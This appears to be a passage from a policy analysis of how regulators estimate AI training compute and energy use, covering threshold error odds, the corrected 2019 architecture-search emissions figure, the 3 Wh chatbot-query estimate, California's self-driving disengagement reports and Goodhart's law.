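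The Commission could estimate training energy the same way, by multiplying the developer's chip-hours by each chip's share of the server's maximum power, and then by a PUE of 1.7. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives about 67,000 MWh, more than twice the more realistic estimates of 24,000 to 30,000 MWh. A developer that disliked the result could measure its own use, and the Code would no longer need its exemption. But the levy works because importers pay for every tonne. Under the AI Act, nobody pays more for a higher energy figure and the public doesn't see it, so a default would have little effect unless it also determined a public label.

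### How often an estimate falls on the wrong side

With a threshold, the size of an error matters less than whether it changes the answer. Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and one standard deviation of the error is a factor of three. Because the error is a multiple, the calculation uses logarithms:

Distance to the threshold = log(10^26 ÷ 5 × 10^25) ÷ log(3) = 0.63 standard deviations

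If the errors follow a normal distribution on this scale, the true value exceeds 10^26 about 26% of the time. The same method gives the chances for other estimates:

| Estimate (FLOP) | Chance that the truth exceeds 10^25 | Chance that the truth exceeds 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 93% | 26% |
| 10^26 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 × 10^26 | Over 99% | 74% |

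An estimate of 5 × 10^25 is thus quite good evidence that a model exceeds the EU's threshold, but poor evidence that it exceeds California's threshold of 10^26. The chance that it exceeds 10^26 is 26% if "a factor of three" means one standard deviation, a range that contains the true value 68% of the time. If the range contains the true value 90% of the time, the chance drops to 15%. Kaplan said outsiders' estimates are typically too high, and if they are too high by a factor of two, the chance drops from 26% to about 10%.

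A regulator can wrongly exempt such a model from the law or wrongly apply the law to it. With a 26% chance that the law covers the model, applying the law is the better choice if a wrong exemption would do more than 2.8 times as much harm as a wrong application. If a wrong application did $500,000 of harm, for example, a wrong exemption would have to do more than about $1.4 million to justify applying the law. The case for applying SB 53's transparency report requirement looks strong, because a report is cheap and a dangerous model that nobody has described could do far more harm. The decision is closer for the EU's testing and security duties, which cost much more.

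The regulator can usually avoid the choice by asking the developer for its records. If the developer's own total is 5 × 10^25, with a standard deviation of 30%, the chance that the true figure exceeds 10^26 is under 1%. An outside estimate near the threshold is a good reason to write to the developer, but a 26% chance that the true figure is over the threshold is far too low to justify a fine.

### The emissions of a language model, 2019

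The best-known wrong figure about AI and energy arose from missing data. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions from training several language models and also examined Google's "neural architecture search", in which software tests thousands of designs to find a better model. Google had published the number of training steps, 979 million, but not the energy used.

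Strubell and colleagues worked out that the search would take 32,623 hours on one of Google's own chips. They left the energy and emissions blank in that row of their table because Google hadn't published how much power those chips drew. Instead, they estimated that on eight Nvidia P100 chips in an average American data centre, the search would have used 656,347 kilowatt-hours and emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2.

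Google researchers, including the people who had run the search, published the real figure in April 2021. It was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, explained the difference:

| What the estimate assumed | What Google did | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size batches of training data | Used batches an eighth of the size | 8 times too high |
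| A large model in every test | Tested a smaller version | 2.3 times too high |
| Nvidia P100 chips | Used its own, more efficient chips | 3.3 times too high |
| A PUE of 1.58 | Used a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |

The first two errors came from misunderstanding the search, and the last two from assuming typical hardware instead of Google's. Strubell later replied that Google's numbers were more correct mainly because Google had used proprietary information. That is fair for the chips and the data centre, but Google's original paper described the smaller tests, although Patterson and colleagues admit that the details were scattered across several sections.

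Publishing the power used per chip would have prevented most of the error. Google later measured it at 208 watts, including the rest of the server. Adding that figure to the row that Strubell and colleagues left incomplete, and keeping their assumptions about the data centre and the grid, gives about 4.6 tonnes. That is less than 50% above the true figure, because the chip-hours in that row were already based on the smaller model.

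Readers then added a second error by treating the emissions from the search as those from training one model. The 2019 paper gave 192 pounds for training one model and 626,155 pounds for the search, and compared the larger figure with a car's lifetime emissions of 126,000 pounds. News outlets turned this into the claim that training an AI model emits as much as five cars. Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, trace the spread of the claim to a tweet showing the paper's table of these figures. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) put the emissions from training the model that Google's search discovered at 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than the 2019 figure for the search.

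A month after the correction, a May 2021 study for the European Parliament on AI and the European Green Deal reported that the search's power use "was determined to be 656,347 kWh for a single run". The study correctly linked the number to architecture search but presented an extrapolation as an experimental result. Hugging Face's *The Environmental Impacts of AI*, a primer written partly for policymakers, made the larger mistake of giving 626,155 pounds as the emissions from training one model.

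It is much harder to show that the figure changed a decision. The European Parliament study recommended documenting the energy use of each AI application, and the AI Act later required developers to document their models' energy use. The figure may have helped, but the study had plenty of other evidence that data centres use a lot of electricity. The 2024 Senate bill described estimates of AI's environmental impact as uncertain and didn't cite an emissions figure.

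The effect on researchers is clearer. Patterson and colleagues credited the 2019 paper with raising awareness and recommended that developers publish their own measurements. Later in 2021, *Primer*, a paper on another architecture search at Google, reported emissions of 2.06 tonnes for that search, a number scaled from the corrected figure.

The original claim kept circulating after it was corrected. In his slides, Patterson (2023) complained that there is no good way to amend published papers with faulty numbers, and noted that the 2019 paper had about 1,500 citations. Nine of the 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues checked in April 2025 still repeated the claim about five cars. By then the five-car figure was also far too low for the largest models. Meta had reported emissions of 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times that figure.

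### The 3 Wh chatbot query

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a web search started with a remark about cost. In early 2023 John Hennessy, who was chairman of Google's parent company and had no connection with OpenAI, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. The article was about how chatbots would affect search companies' expenses.

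In October 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries (now de Vries-Gao) combined this remark with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search to get about 3 Wh. De Vries also divided an outside estimate of ChatGPT's electricity use, 564 MWh a day, by 195 million requests a day to get 2.9 Wh. The two results seemed to confirm each other, but the first depended on an offhand comparison and the second on a guess about how many servers OpenAI used.

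News articles soon attributed the number to more authoritative sources. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) attributed 2.9 Wh to the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, and reported its warning about pressure on electricity supplies. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) attributed the comparison with a Google search to the International Energy Agency. A reader of both articles could easily have thought that two expert bodies had measured the same thing. Luccioni and colleagues found that 53 of the 100 articles they studied repeated the 3 Wh figure or the search comparison, while only five called for caution.

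A repeated figure for one query also became the basis for a forecast. Trindade Pereira (2025) reported for Euronews that, with 9 billion searches a day, ChatGPT-style queries would add nearly 10 terawatt-hours a year to electricity demand. At 2.9 Wh each, the queries would use 9.5 terawatt-hours a year, but they would replace searches that already used about 1. At 0.3 Wh each, the same as the old figure for a search, they would add nothing.

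Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimated in February 2025 that a typical query used about 0.3 Wh. It assumed newer chips and shorter answers than the older estimate, which was based on an average answer of about 1,500 words, according to PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy*. That summer, Altman gave a figure of 0.34 Wh and Google gave one of 0.24 Wh. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed Altman's figure but pointed out how much Altman left unexplained. Mytton also called the figure several orders of magnitude below most estimates, although the most common estimate was only nine times higher.

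The 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT may have been less wrong for its time than it now looks. Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its median prompt, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Google's models weren't ChatGPT, so this doesn't confirm the estimate, but it suggests that a large part of the mistake was repeating a 2023 figure in 2025.

Policy documents have since started using the lower figures. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, uses 0.2 Wh per request for a rough calculation about a future with billions of AI agents. This risks the opposite error, an underestimate like the one Garland and Heneghan modelled for universities, because agents' requests can be much longer than a person's. Maksimov still included the old number in June 2026, citing the range from 0.24 to 3 Wh as evidence that the United States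 needs compulsory reporting.

The 3 Wh figure shaped news coverage and the case for reporting rules. It could also have led utilities to plan for too much demand, but this history includes no evidence that any utility built a power station because of it. Forecasters have better evidence of future demand, such as the power that companies request for new data centres.

### California's disengagement reports

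California's reports on self-driving cars included a compulsory count and a measure of use, and they were published under the company's name. AI incident reports lack all three. The California reports still failed as a way to compare companies, because each company had a lot of freedom over what to count.

Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing cars with a safety driver had to report their mileage and "disengagements" each year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed, or if the driver had to take over for the car to operate safely. The company decided whether a takeover had been necessary. In its first report, Google said its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles.

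Apple's reports show how much the definition of a disengagement could matter. At first Apple reported almost every disengagement, with 76,557 in about 23,600 miles, or one every 0.3 miles. In July 2018 it began to count only "important" disengagements and reported 28 in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Better software could explain some of this roughly 6,500-fold improvement, but most of it must have come from the new definition.

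Journalists used the reports to rank companies anyway. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with one every 13,219. Baidu had reported only six disengagements, so from chance alone its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000. The ranking would therefore have meant little even if both companies had counted disengagements the same way. Tesla mostly stayed out of the comparison because it classed its Full Self-Driving software as driver assistance, which the rules didn't cover.

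Companies also objected to the disengagement rate. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in January 2020 that it was a poor measure of whether a car was safe enough to carry passengers without a driver. Vogt had an obvious interest in the question, but later events partly supported his argument. For 2022 Cruise reported nine disengagements in 863,000 miles, one of the best rates in California. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path by another vehicle. The 2022 rate had given no warning of such a crash, though one crash doesn't prove the rate was wrong, especially as it came from cars with safety drivers.

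The state's response to that crash is the clearest example here of missing information changing a decision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because, it said, the company had withheld video of the car dragging the pedestrian. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report about the crash with federal investigators. By contrast, no well-known permit decision depended on a company's disengagement rate. Disengagement reports did affect companies' reputations. They may also have made testing more dangerous by discouraging safety drivers from taking over, but nobody has demonstrated this.

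In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would drop the annual disengagement report. Companies would instead report events such as system failures that affect driving, vehicles stuck in the road and hard braking. These are better measures because a car's sensors can record hard braking above a fixed limit without relying on the company's judgement. Deciding which system failures affect driving still requires judgement.

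### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. A measure is useful because it normally changes along with what it is meant to track. Once people gain from a better number, they look for ways to raise or lower it without changing anything else.

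Whatever Apple's motive, its new definition changed the count without changing the cars. Companies can also change their behaviour to suit the measure. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees, and economists have found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. Some of those firms stayed small to avoid the rules, and others may have misreported their size.

An AI developer could similarly stop training just below 10^26 FLOP, or distil a model from a stronger one, since SB 53's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation. It could lower its median energy per prompt by adding millions of very short automatic requests, even as its total electricity use rose. It could also reduce its incident count by searching for incidents less thoroughly.

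There is no good public evidence that developers have done any of this to avoid a reporting law. Kaplan's statement that most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 operations isn't evidence of it, because efficient training saves money whatever the threshold is. If California collected every developer's totals, it could check for a cluster just below the threshold, as the economists did in France, but developers below the threshold don't have to report theirs.

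A regulator can make a figure harder to game by asking for its components. A developer that has to report total energy, total requests and the mean for each kind of task can't conceal much by choosing a flattering median. The extra detail takes more work to produce, but developers need most of it to run their services anyway.

### When a rough figure is good enough

Garland and Heneghan defend estimates by outsiders, despite the wide range of their own results and the histories of the 2019 estimate and the 3 Wh query, which could suggest that outsiders should stop guessing. They argue that an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still help an institution to budget, compare policies and check what its supplier later discloses.

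Whether an error in the estimated energy use of a chatbot query matters depends on the decision. Epoch AI puts an average American household's electricity use at over 28,000 Wh a day. Ten queries would add 3 Wh at the low estimate and 30 Wh at the high one, or about 0.01% and 0.1%. Someone deciding whether to feel guilty about using a chatbot would reach the same answer with either estimate. The error matters a great deal to a planner considering 9 billion queries a day, because at that volume the two estimates differ by about 9 terawatt-hours a year.

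Disclosing a few details can also make rough estimates much more accurate. Patterson and colleagues tested two public calculators that estimate emissions from details such as the chip, running time and location. The calculators' estimates ranged from about half to 2.4 times the figures based on measurements. That error is large by accounting standards but far smaller than a factor of 88.

A bad estimate may prompt a developer to publish a better one. Google published its measurements after outsiders had overestimated its emissions, and Altman and Google published their per-query figures after two years of headlines about an estimate of 3 Wh. The high estimates worked a little like the carbon levy's default, because the companies could improve their reputations by replacing them. This suggests that overestimates are more likely to be corrected than underestimates, since developers have little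 reason to challenge an estimate that is too low.

For the electricity grid, the more urgent problem is often that nobody has the right kind of figure. Maksimov argues that missing data force grid operators into cautious and expensive plans. This is plausible, though operators would have to allow for uncertain growth in demand even if every data centre reported perfectly. The evidence of risks to reliability is firmer. In Virginia, 60 data centres disconnected from the grid at once after a voltage fluctuation, and operators had to cut power generation quickly to prevent wider outages. They couldn't have foreseen this from an annual energy total, because they needed to know how the sites' equipment would react within seconds. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability, issued its highest level of alert about such loads. The first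 action it called for was to collect detailed information about them.
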